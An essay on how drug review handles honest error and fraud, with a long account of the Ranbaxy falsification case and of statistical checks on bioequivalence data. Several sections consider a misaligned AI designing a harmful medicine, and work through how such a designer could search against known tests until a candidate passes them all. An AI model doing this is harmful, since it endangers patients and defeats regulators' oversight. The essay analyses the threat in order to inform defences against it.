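# Drug review designed for honest error and fraud, and what remains of it against a hostile designer

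## How drug review works and whom it expects to deal with

In drug review, a government agency decides whether a company may sell a medicine. The agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the European Medicines Agency in the European Union, and dozens of other national and regional bodies work similarly. Each deals with a *sponsor*, the company or body that applies for approval and supplies the evidence. The sponsor does not have to be the one that discovered the medicine.

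*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces the gradual development of American drug review back more than a century. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect and remove drugs only once they were on the market, although the first vaccines had faced something like approval before sale since 1902. Review of drugs before sale began in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962, both after regulatory crises.

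Under these rules, regulators expect most sponsors to be honest but fallible, and a few to falsify data. A newer worry is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might design a vaccine or medicine to pass every test and still do harm. How much the existing checks would help depends on what each one measures and who carries it out.

### From the laboratory to the market

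Testing begins in laboratories and in animals. The sponsor runs these studies, or pays others to run them, to learn how the drug works and whether people are likely to tolerate it. Many are *assays*, laboratory tests that each measure one property of a substance, such as its potency. Animal studies usually involve several species, according to Emory Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials*. FDA has begun to phase out animal tests, starting with those for monoclonal antibodies and similar biological therapies. Xtalks, a trade publication, lists the replacements as cell lines, miniature lab-grown tissues and AI-based computer models of toxicity.

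Before giving a drug to volunteers, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application. It contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials and any earlier results in people. According to *Step 3*, FDA's guide to clinical research, the agency then has 30 days to respond. A team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist reviews the application to decide whether the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. If it would, the agency can impose a *clinical hold*, though it rarely does. More often it sends comments, and sponsors don't have to follow its suggestions on trial design.

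Trials in people follow in three phases. The figures below are FDA's own.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, mostly healthy | Several months | Safety and dosage | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, first signs of efficacy | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | About 25–30% |

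Multiplied together, these shares mean that only six or seven drugs in every hundred get through all three phases. The sponsor designs the trials, pays for them and collects the results, often through a contract research organisation, a firm that runs studies for a fee. Asked for the biggest myth about clinical trials on Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues' *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter said that some people think FDA performs them. Even during a trial, the agency learns of serious side effects because the sponsor must report them.

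A sponsor that is satisfied with its results compiles them, along with manufacturing information, into a large dossier called a new drug application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers mainly consider the drug's safety and effectiveness in its proposed use, the wording of its label, and the adequacy of its manufacturing. They work from the sponsor's data. FDA's *Development & Approval Process* says the agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", although it does limited research on standards of quality, safety and effectiveness. A standard review takes about ten months and a priority review six.

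The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, drawn from adequate and well-controlled investigations. These investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation, according to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). All three can mislead an investigator even when everyone involved is honest. Trials guard against them by comparing patients on the drug with a control group, assigning patients to the groups at random, and blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received what. Vaccines and other biological products fall under a separate statute that requires them to be "safe, pure, and potent", but FDA interprets potency to include effectiveness and generally looks for the same kind of evidence.

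FDA long expected two such trials. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. The confirmatory evidence may come from laboratory science on how the drug works, from animal models or from related drugs. FDA issued draft guidance in June and took comments until 22 September, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026). For serious diseases, FDA can also grant accelerated approval based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a stand-in measure such as tumour size that should predict a benefit to patients. It can then require trials of the benefit itself.

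The FDA gathers most of its own evidence through inspections. Its staff visit factories and the clinics where trials took place, usually as part of an application and more rarely after a tip-off, as Slate (2015) reported. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of inspection documents from 1998 to 2013, identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found significant evidence of objectionable conditions or practices at a trial site.

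After approving a drug, FDA can still order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. It monitors inspections, health databases and reports of *adverse events*, the harms patients suffer while taking a drug. According to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*, it has begun to merge its several systems for collecting those reports. But Carpenter and Ezell cite a count showing that, for drugs approved in 2008, sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies five years later. The agency is also short of staff. In November, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that it had yet to recover from a mass departure the year before.

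### What approval regulation takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell call this arrangement *approval regulation*. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. To judge whether approval regulation would suit advanced AI models, they set out the conditions that make it workable for medicines.

The regulator needs an identifiable product, and a molecule is one. It also needs to know which firms are active, and patents help because a company must patent its molecule to profit from it. The regulator must be able to see that testing is under way, which is nearly automatic for trials in people because the drug must be registered with the FDA and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part. Secret development and sale must be difficult, and insurers help by paying only for listed products from recognised providers. Finally,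 the industry must be small enough for the regulator to watch.

The remaining condition is that regulators know which harms to look for and have methods to measure them. A drug could in theory go wrong in infinitely many ways, but Carpenter and Ezell judge the possibilities to be usually quite manageable in practice. Their example is liver damage. Many drugs place heavy demands on the liver, and researchers have studied the risk long enough to have a set of measurements and statistics for it. Trials enrol enough people for reviewers to estimate how often the known harms occur. Even with biological products that carry a risk of transmission, specialists know at least some of the warning signs.

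Most of these conditions would still hold if a drug's designer were hostile. The product would be identifiable, the sponsor would have a name and address, and trials in people would be hard to hide. But the assumption about harm would fail. Regulators compiled their list of known harms from the ways drugs have hurt people by accident, and anyone who sets out to do harm has a reason to choose something not on it. Carpenter and Ezell discuss a version of this problem for AI. They use the writer Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to believe that the past already contains every harm that could occur. They consider drugs much less prone to it than AI, which is fair when nobody is trying to cause harm.

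Drug review also relies on companies' need for future approvals. They earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. That need would not restrain a designer with aims other than selling medicines.

### Honest error, fraud and the hostile designer

Drug review needs three *threat models*. Security engineers begin with a threat model, which is a statement of what can go wrong, who might cause it, and what those people know and can do.

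*Honest error* is a fault that nobody intended, such as an impurity in a batch or a useless drug doing well in a trial by luck. Controls, blinding and repetition are good remedies because nobody is shaping these errors to get past them.

*Fraud* means false data or records that a sponsor submits to win approval, usually for profit. FDA (1991) set out the agency's policy on such cases shortly after it had investigated generic drug makers for untrue statements and for illegal gratuities to FDA employees. The agency had found patterns of discrepancies broad enough to put all of those applicants' data in doubt. The Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy was a later, larger case.

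A *hostile designer* is a person or an AI that designs the product itself to pass the known tests and still do harm. The designer may not be the sponsor, since an honest company could submit a molecule that an AI system designed for it.

Fraud and hostile design require different defences. In a fraud the data are false, but the product is usually an ordinary one, perhaps a passable copy of an existing drug that the company never put through the required study. The fraudster hopes to sell it for years and gains nothing from injured patients. A hostile designer may submit entirely true data about a product that is meant to harm. Investigators uncover fraud by finding a mismatch, such as one between the dossier and the hospital's records, or between a reported value and a second laboratory's result. A hostile design need not produce any mismatch. If the patients existed and the assays were run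 as described, a second laboratory that repeats the assays will get the same good results. Better *data integrity*, meaning data that are complete, accurate and recorded as they arose, therefore protects well against fraud but does little to stop a harmful product whose data are true.

Real cases can fall between these categories. A seller might doctor a product to fool a particular assay for money, without any wish to hurt anyone.

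### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer scientists Anderson and Needham drew a similar distinction in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). They examined cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish whom they are dealing with. Experts kept getting these protocols wrong, even though a typical one has only two to five messages, because the protocols must work over a network that an opponent may control. Such a network behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", which Anderson and Needham called Satan's computer. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, merely breaks down. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes the difference as one between random faults and an intelligent adversary who wants the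 system to fail in the worst way at the worst time.

One of Anderson and Needham's examples shows how a system can fail although every part of it works. In a protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982, Alice signs a fresh key and a timestamp, then encrypts the package so that only Bob can open it. Bob can open it, keep the signed contents, encrypt them again for Charlie and pass himself off as Alice until the timestamp expires. The signature and encryption are both sound, but Alice's signed message leaves out Bob's name. Nobody noticed this flaw for twelve years, and a flaw in a protocol that Needham had published with Schroeder in 1978 lasted seventeen. Anderson and Needham observe that designers can always check for "the old familiar sins", but every so often someone finds a new twist.

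A list of known toxicities also covers only familiar failures, and the human body is far more complicated than a protocol of five messages. The comparison is limited, though, because an opponent on a network can interfere with every exchange, whereas the designer of a medicine acts once and leaves a fixed product that doctors and regulators can study for years. Anderson and Needham also warn against preparing only for brilliant attackers. In surveys of banking systems and utility meters, the great majority of real security failures came from opportunists who exploited blunders in design and management. A drug regulator that neglected ordinary error and fraud to prepare for a brilliant hostile designer would probably do more harm than good.

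### Five tests against chance and against a designer

A small calculation shows how much the threat model matters. Suppose a regulator has five tests that each detect 80% of faulty products and miss independently of one another. A product with a random fault passes any one test with probability 0.2 and all five with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so about three in 10,000 such products get through.

Prasad and Makary use the same reasoning to explain why the FDA used to want two trials. An ineffective drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance in two, because it has to be "lucky twice".

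Suppose a designer can try harmful candidates against the same five tests before submitting anything. Each candidate still has a 0.032% chance of passing them all, so the designer needs on average 1/0.00032, or 3,125, attempts to find one that does. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of having found at least one is 96%. The regulator receives only the candidate that passed and doesn't see the failures. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators see little of the products that companies abandon along the way.

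If sound products always pass, a clean result on all five tests divides the odds that a product has a random fault, rather than being sound, by 3,125. But when a designer submits only products that have already passed, a clean result is certain whether or not the product is harmful, so the regulator learns nothing about harm from it.

Adding more tests of the same kind does not fix this. The table compares the random fault with two designers. One searches blindly and learns only whether a candidate passed every test. The other sees each test result separately and can correct one failure without causing others, which takes about five attempts per test.

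| Known tests | Chance that a random fault passes | Attempts needed, blind search | Attempts needed, one test at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,125 | 25 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 15,625 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | About 9.8 million | 50 |

Doubling the number of tests from five to ten makes a random fault 3,125 times less likely to get through. It only makes the designer's search harder, and a designer who can do the extra work still ends up with a product that passes. That extra work is large if the designer searches blindly, but trivial if the designer can work through the tests one by one. Real design problems presumably fall somewhere in between.

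The example depends on assumptions that often fail, mostly in the regulator's favour. It assumes that the 20% of faulty products a test misses have a kind of fault that the test does not measure. If the misses come from noisy measurement instead, the designer's search selects candidates that passed by luck, and each test would catch four in five of them when the regulator reran it. Some tests may also measure the harm so directly that no harmful candidate can pass, however long the designer searches.

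Attempts also cost money. Prasad and Makary put the price of a single pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, so 3,125 of them would cost between $94 billion and $469 billion and take years. Nobody can search against real Phase 3 trials in this way, but a designer could search against a cheap assay. A designer with a computer model of toxicity of the kind that FDA now wants in place of some animal tests, or a good copy of one, could search against that too.

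The calculation also depends on the designer knowing the tests. A sixth test that the designer had not anticipated would still have an 80% chance of catching the product, provided it misses independently of the other five.

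## Falsified applications: the generic drug scandal and Ranbaxy

In July 1988 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives began investigating dealings between generic drug companies and the FDA staff who handled their applications. By the summer of 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken *illegal gratuities* (payments to officials in connection with their duties) and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. These counts come from *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), which FDA issued that September in response.

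Generic drugs were an easy target for fraud because their approval depends on few studies. A generic company files an abbreviated application without repeating the original sponsor's clinical trials. The application rests largely on a *bioequivalence study*, which shows that the copy reaches the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the original, and on records of the drug's manufacture and shelf life. A company that falsified one or two of these studies or records could win approval for a product that nobody had properly tested.

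Generic companies also had a financial reason to file quickly. Under a 1984 law, the first company to challenge a patent successfully gets six months as the only generic seller. During that time it can charge up to 80% of the brand-name price, according to *Dirty medicine*, a Fortune magazine investigation (Eban, 2013). Once competitors arrive, the price drops to about 5%. After the scandal, FDA required generic companies to make three large trial batches, pass an inspection and have an independent firm run the bioequivalence tests. Ranbaxy later found ways around these requirements.

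### The Application Integrity Policy

The premise of the 1991 policy, now called the Application Integrity Policy, is that FDA relies on the sponsor's data to decide whether to approve a product. FDA wrote that "the principal basis for this determination is the data in the application."

FDA invokes the policy when it finds a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about a firm's data. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* defines a pattern for staff as more than one error or act on a subject that matters to the evaluation. FDA refused commenters' requests to limit the policy to deliberate fraud, because sloppy data can be just as unreliable. The policy therefore covers honest error as well as fraud, and FDA can act without deciding which it has found.

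The agency also declined to limit the policy to applications in which it had already found false data. Every company that gave illegal gratuities to FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent data, and when FDA found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it usually found more in the others.

Once FDA invokes the policy, its reviewers stop scientific work on the affected applications while the agency carries out a *validity assessment*. The agency determines how far the wrongdoing extends, inspects the firm and reviews the firm's own audit. If it finds that fraud has made an application unreliable, it ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, even if the firm offers to replace the bad data. The firm must file a new application, and its chief executive or another senior official must certify that the contents are true.

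To regain FDA's trust, a firm is expected to cooperate with investigators and identify everyone who may have been involved. It must remove those people from authority over anything FDA regulates, commission an internal review with outside consultants, and commit in writing to a plan for preventing further wrongdoing. FDA then inspects the firm again to see whether it has carried out the plan, and may ask it to retest its products. When a commenter cited a case in which a consultant had failed to uncover false statements, FDA replied that it would always investigate for itself.

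Another commenter said that a company that discovered its own fraud would have no reason to come forward if it thought FDA was unlikely to find it. FDA agreed that incentives for disclosure were important but did not add any, because it thought they belonged in a broader policy on penalties.

Despite the suspension, FDA can keep reviewing a product if it could be a major advance, if patients need it for medical reasons, or if no other company can supply enough of it.

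### What Dinesh Thakur found

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest generic drug company and sold drugs in more than a hundred countries. In August 2004 its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, learned that World Health Organization inspectors had found identical results for different patients in studies of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs run by Vimta, a contract research organisation. A colleague told Kumar that the problem extended well beyond Vimta. Kumar asked Dinesh Thakur, whose job included compiling data for the company's US applications, to find out how widespread it was.

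Thakur had each of his project managers take one part of the world and compare the company's manufacturing data with its claims to regulators. Eban recounts that they had enough for a first report after ten days. In Brazil, Ranbaxy had won approval for 163 products since 2000 but had fully and accurately tested only eight. Company scientists told the team that they had used brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence studies, which made the generics look excellent. Former employees also described tests on small laboratory batches that Ranbaxy passed off as the large batches the FDA required.

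Late in 2004 Kumar told a board committee that data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries were partly fabricated. The company did not give him the authority he wanted to fix the problem, and he resigned within two days. Thakur stayed until April 2005, when the company accused him of visiting pornographic websites at work. He denied it, said someone had tampered with the computer records, and left.

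On 15 August 2005 Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to the World Health Organization. Nobody replied. He then wrote to the FDA commissioner, and an official in the agency's drug centre arranged a call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. The official explained that the FDA had approved the drug before Thakur made contact and could reverse the decision only with proof of fraud.

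Eban's account draws on interviews and more than 1,000 confidential company documents. Ranbaxy declined to be interviewed, a spokesperson for its former chief executive Malvinder Singh denied any impropriety, and Vimta said it had carried out its studies as required. The best-documented part of the fraud concerns tests of the drugs' shelf life.

### False dates and missing samples

A drug's expiry date comes from *stability testing*. The company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity, removes some at intervals, for example after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and checks whether they have lost strength or developed impurities. The results are valid only if both the storage conditions and the test dates are correct.

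In February 2006, FDA inspectors found hundreds of stability-test samples in refrigerators at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in northern India. Many were meant to be stored at room temperature or, for accelerated tests, at higher temperatures. Cold generally slows the deterioration these tests are meant to detect. The logbooks had no record of what the samples were or why they were refrigerated.

In a letter to Singh about the plant, FDA (2009) said that Ranbaxy had reported tests as several months apart when it had carried them out on the same day or within a few days of each other. Ranbaxy's own audit found 239 samples for US applications in the refrigerators, where some had been kept for up to an estimated 201 days. Of the 239 samples, 129 belonged to ongoing studies. All 171 test reports on them gave wrong dates, and the audit also found 122 wrong test results. The corrected results still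 met the drugs' specifications, but this is weak reassurance because the samples had been refrigerated.

Some of the errors, such as miscopied figures, could have been carelessness, but others are hard to explain that way. At Batamandi, a unit of the same site, batch records bore the signatures or initials of employees who were not in the building on the dates shown. At Dewas, a plant in central India, Ranbaxy submitted stability results in at least nineteen instances when it had no samples to test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012). For at least 89 batches, it did the tests months after the dates it reported, with delays of up to a year and a half.

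In 2007 Ranbaxy sent FDA two sets of corrected reports on the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. One set disclosed that samples had been refrigerated for up to 116 days, while the other did not mention refrigeration. Some test dates and results also differed.

### From import ban to guilty plea

FDA moved slowly. The table shows how long each step took, counting from Thakur's first letter.

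| Date | Event | Time since first letter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2006 | FDA inspectors arrive at Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
| 15 June 2006 | FDA sends a warning letter and stops considering new applications from the plant | 10 months |
| 14 February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's US headquarters | 1 year 6 months |
| 16 September 2008 | FDA blocks imports from Paonta Sahib and Dewas | 3 years 1 month |
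| 25 February 2009 | FDA invokes the Application Integrity Policy against Paonta Sahib | 3 years 6 months |
| 25 January 2012 | Justice Department files a complaint and consent decree | 6 years 5 months |
| 13 May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty | 7 years 9 months |

The 2008 import ban affected more than 30 generic drugs. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib* described the ban as a preventive measure and stated that the agency had no evidence of harm to any patient. FDA kept allowing imports of one of the drugs, ganciclovir capsules, an antiviral, because Ranbaxy was the only supplier to the United States.

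Five months later FDA invoked the Application Integrity Policy and suspended its review of applications with data from Paonta Sahib. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Takes Regulatory Action against Ranbaxy India Plant* (2009), the agency still had no evidence that the drugs on sale failed their specifications. That is hard to reconcile with its own findings from 2006, when inspectors took samples of Sotret, an acne drug, and found that it broke down well before its expiry date. Ranbaxy had blamed FDA's testing method.

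The *consent decree* of 2012, a settlement that a court can enforce, stopped several Ranbaxy plants from making drugs for the US market until they met FDA's standards. Its other main terms, listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert to audit its applications, withdraw any that contained false data, and set up a separate office of data reliability. Ranbaxy also gave up its six months of exclusive sales on three pending generics, as MDedge's *Feds Bar Generic Drug Maker Ranbaxy* reported. By August, FDA had withdrawn 27 applications at the company's request, according to Gaffney's *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (2012).

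In May 2013 the US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three under the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act and four for false statements to FDA. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* breaks the $500 million penalty down into a $130 million fine, $20 million in forfeited assets and $350 million to settle civil claims. The company admitted that it had known in January 2003 that a batch of Sotret had failed a stability test, but kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months. It also admitted that consultants had warned it of manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005.

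Ranbaxy's guilty plea covers only part of what Thakur alleged. The company admitted selling adulterated drugs, reporting failed tests late and giving false dates for stability tests. The plea did not include the allegation that Ranbaxy used brand-name drugs in place of its own in bioequivalence studies. The civil settlement resolved broader claims without deciding whether they were true.

Ranbaxy's trouble with regulators continued after the case. In January 2014, eight months after the plea, FDA inspected another of its Indian plants, at Toansa, and barred the plant from making drugs for the US market. Sun Pharma completed its takeover of Ranbaxy in 2015. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* includes a May 2023 letter about non-compliance with the decree at a third plant, Mohali. As of August 2026, Paonta Sahib was still on FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*,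 more than seventeen years after being added. FDA has added only one other firm since then, a Florida company that it removed in 2021.

### What exposed the fraud

FDA had inspected Paonta Sahib in December 2004, shortly after Kumar spoke to the board, and passed it. In February 2006 its inspectors returned with Thakur's information and found the refrigerators. The two visits are not perfectly comparable, since Ranbaxy had decided in the meantime to move production of its US drugs there from Dewas. But the inspectors now knew to look at stability testing, and to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because Thakur had told FDA that the company forged records overnight.

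Without him, the fraud might have lasted much longer. Patients were unlikely to expose it, because someone whose generic antibiotic fails can rarely tell whether the drug or the infection is to blame. Adverse-event reports were not much help either. A company that falsifies its applications can also withhold the reports that might expose it. Former employees told Eban that until 2005 Ranbaxy had no working patient-safety department, and complaints piled up in boxes instead of going to FDA.

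The inspectors succeeded in 2006 even though FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January Thakur warned the agency that senior managers had moved into the plants and were producing documents for the visit. Advance notice was normal for foreign inspections. Eban reported that domestic inspections came unannounced and could last up to six weeks, while foreign ones could be over in less than a week. In 2009 FDA inspected 11% of foreign drug plants and 40% of domestic ones, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

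FDA has since placed staff in India and tried unannounced inspections there and in China. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants. A staff shortage may limit their number, but surprise visits would make it harder to forge records overnight.

### Defences that need a human wrongdoer

Fraud on Ranbaxy's scale required many participants, any of whom could have become an informant. Employees had to invent results and sign for absent colleagues, and managers had to approve the dossiers. Thakur said the fraud was common knowledge among senior managers, and other former executives also spoke to investigators. A misaligned AI that designed a harmful medicine would not need accomplices. If an honest company then tested the medicine properly and reported the true results, its employees would have no fraud to disclose.

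American law also rewards informants through the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of the recovery. Wiley Rein's *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* explains that Thakur filed such a suit in April 2007. He received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal share of the civil settlement. A reward that large might persuade someone to risk a career, but it can only bring out what someone already knows.

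The threat of prosecution had some effect at Ranbaxy. An executive responsible for Europe objected to filing false data and told colleagues that he or she did not intend to go to prison there. But the threat did not stop the company, and prosecutors charged none of its executives. The financial penalty was not overwhelming either. FDA let Ranbaxy keep its exclusive right to launch the first generic version of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug, which brought in $600 million in the six months from November 2011. This was revenue, not profit, and Ranbaxy lost business elsewhere, but the comparison suggests that a large company could treat even a record penalty as a cost of doing business.

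Punishment would be even less useful against an AI, which has no money or liberty to lose in the ordinary sense, but it could still influence the company that submits the product. If sponsors were liable for harm from medicines that AI systems designed for them, they would have a reason to examine those designs more closely, though they might not know what to look for.

FDA's control over future approvals had a clearer effect on Ranbaxy. In November 2006 Singh led a delegation to ask the agency to resume accepting applications from Paonta Sahib. FDA refused and asked for the reports of the company's outside auditor, which Ranbaxy had been withholding as confidential. Economists have modelled this kind of bargaining between sponsors and regulators, but a regulator has this leverage only over a firm that expects to return with another product. The leverage is also weak when patients have no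 alternative. FDA made an exception for ganciclovir because there was no other supplier, and the Application Integrity Policy allows exceptions for major medical advances. A sponsor with the only vaccine in an epidemic would have a much stronger position than a maker of generic antibiotics.

FDA suspects all of a dishonest firm's applications because employees who falsify one dossier have probably falsified others under the same managers and pressures. That inference need not hold for a hostile designer, who could tamper with one product and leave hundreds sound. An audit of the sound products would then make the tampered one look safer than it was.

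FDA's powers over the product itself depend less on motive. It can refuse imports, withdraw approvals and seek recalls without showing that anyone meant to cause harm. American law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory broke manufacturing rules, even if no one has found a defect in it. FDA could use these powers against a hostile designer's medicine too, once it had a reason to. In Ranbaxy's case, the reason came from an informant and from records that contradicted each other.

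The tests on Sotret were an exception. FDA inspectors took the drug from the plant and measured how fast it broke down, so the result did not depend on Ranbaxy's honesty or on anyone coming forward. A regulator could test a hostile designer's product the same way, but it would have to choose the right property to measure.

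## Bioequivalence data checked by statistics and by re-testing the samples

Ranbaxy's false records were discovered after an employee contacted FDA. In several later cases, all involving bioequivalence studies, the agency's own reviewers found signs of falsification in data from contract research organisations. For one study, FDA also collected the volunteers' blood plasma and measured it again.

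### How a bioequivalence study works

In the usual design, called a *crossover*, each volunteer takes the generic drug (the *test* product) in one period and the brand-name original (the *reference*) in another, in random order. Comparing each person's two periods removes most of the differences between people. *Development and Validation of a LC-MS/MS Method for the Simultaneous Estimation* describes a typical study of a Ranbaxy blood-pressure tablet. The study enrolled 42 healthy adults and took 25 blood samples from each in each period, the last three days after the dose, for a total of 2,100 samples if nobody dropped out. FDA distinguishes the clinical site, which gives the doses and draws the blood, from the analytical site, which measures how much of the drug each sample contains.

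One person's measurements from one period, plotted against time, form a curve called a *concentration profile*. Analysts reduce each curve to two numbers, the peak concentration (Cmax) and the area under the curve (AUC), which reflects how much of the drug reached the blood in total. For each number, they estimate the average ratio of test to reference.

*Efficient model-based bioequivalence testing* (Möllenhoff, Loingeville and colleagues) describes the classical next step as two one-sided tests, one checking that the ratio is above 80% and the other that it is below 125%. With a 5% chance of error in each test, a product passes both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely between 80% and 125%. Analysts work with the logarithms of the ratios, and on that scale the two limits are equally far from 100%.

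If *d* is the average log ratio and SE its standard error, the interval runs from exp(*d* − *t* × SE) to exp(*d* + *t* × SE), where *t* is about 1.68 for a study of 42 people. Suppose the drug's level in one person varies by about 25% from one occasion to the next. A product with an observed ratio of 1.03 then has an interval of 0.94 to 1.13 and passes, while one with a ratio of 1.15 has an interval of 1.05 to 1.26 and just fails. A firm with the second result could turn it into a pass by making fairly small changes to the data.

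### Two groups that should be one

Kara Scheibner, who inspects contract laboratories for FDA, teaches others to spot such changes with an example built from altered data. In her example, from *Analytical Data Integrity*, the study as a whole has a Cmax ratio of 1.03, with limits of 0.9 and 1.2, so it passes. But when she plots the volunteers' ratios one after another, they are mostly high at first and drop sharply after the midpoint.

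| Volunteers | Ratio of test to reference | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.4 | 1.2–1.6 | Fails |
| Second group | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | Fails |
| Whole study | 1.03 | 0.9–1.2 | Passes |

The first group absorbed too much of the generic and the second too little, and the two errors nearly cancel out. Both groups took the same tablets and came from the same population, so the drug doesn't explain the change. If the limits are 90% intervals, the groups' ratios are about three and a half standard errors apart. Chance would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one study in a thousand if the reviewer had chosen the dividing line beforehand, but more often if the reviewer chose it after looking at the data.

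Dishonest firms have a reason to produce this pattern. Regulators have documented firms looking at partial results and then manipulating the rest (Fuglsang, 2021, *Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials*). A firm that sees its product failing halfway through needs errors in the opposite direction to bring the average back towards 1.

*Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) describes a more extreme case from FDA's files. One clinic gave the drugs to two groups of volunteers a week apart. In the first group, the average peak concentration was 1,342 nanograms per millilitre on the generic and 416 on the original. In the second, it was 465 on the generic and 1,094 on the original, almost as if someone had swapped the labels. FDA suspected a switch during dosing, sampling or analysis. The applicant offered to repeat the study elsewhere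 but did not explain the difference.

### Curves that match too well

The other main warning sign is a pair of volunteers with almost the same concentration profile. People absorb and clear a drug at different speeds, so two volunteers should rarely produce curves that overlap from the first sample to the last. A match may mean that the laboratory measured one person's blood twice and recorded it under two names. Scheibner's example has 18 such pairs. One pair could be a coincidence or an accidental switch of tubes, so inspectors look on site for records of a mistake or of an intention to alter results. In Ren's case, they found a laboratory notebook that listed pairs of volunteers with nearly identical curves.

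FDA and other regulators use software to search for both signs. *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2024) lists FDA's program, DABERS, and two sets of routines that Fuglsang wrote, Buster and SaToWIB. These programs plot the ratios by date or laboratory batch and recalculate the confidence interval as each volunteer's results come in, which can show when a failing study began to recover. They also compare every pair of curves and rank the pairs by similarity. A crossover study of 50 people has 100 curves, or 4,950 pairs, too many for a reviewer to compare by eye.

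Reviewers can also compare different studies. FDA has developed a tool that compares only their reference arms, after adjusting for dose, because the brand-name drug should behave much the same in every laboratory. Ren describes using other companies' applications for the same drug as controls, and finding products that had failed at one contract firm with many volunteers but passed at the suspect site with fewer.

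This work has changed how FDA treats inspections. In 2021, FDA rejected every study that two Indian firms, Panexcell and Synchron, had ever submitted. According to *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors* (Tampal, 2023), FDA relied mainly on its reviewers' analysis, and its inspectors had issued no formal list of objections at one of the two sites. Some of the firms' clients protested that FDA's inspections and their own audits had found nothing wrong. FDA answered that past inspections offer too little reassurance when someone has manipulated data on purpose.

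The decision affected 100 to 200 generic drug applications, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. FDA changed the approved drugs' rating to "BX", so they stay on the market, but FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the original. Tampal reported no significant signs of harm or lack of effect in patients. Many of the products may have been adequate copies, although adverse-event reports would probably miss a generic that was somewhat too strong or too weak.

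### Why a suspicious pattern is not proof

Schütz points out that bioequivalence studies lack the ideal statistical test for fraud, one that would calculate how often unmanipulated data would look as strange as the data in hand. The available methods are exploratory, and two experts can read the same plot differently. Some methods are also weak. For example, checking whether high and low values follow each other in suspiciously long runs has little power to detect manipulation. If a study measures several substances, the results for each may conflict.

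Honest studies can also produce odd data. When a firm doses its volunteers in groups, the groups may differ by chance, and Schütz warns against treating such a difference as a sign of manipulation. The same caution applies to the teaching example, although a ratio is very unlikely to fall from 1.4 to 0.7 by chance.

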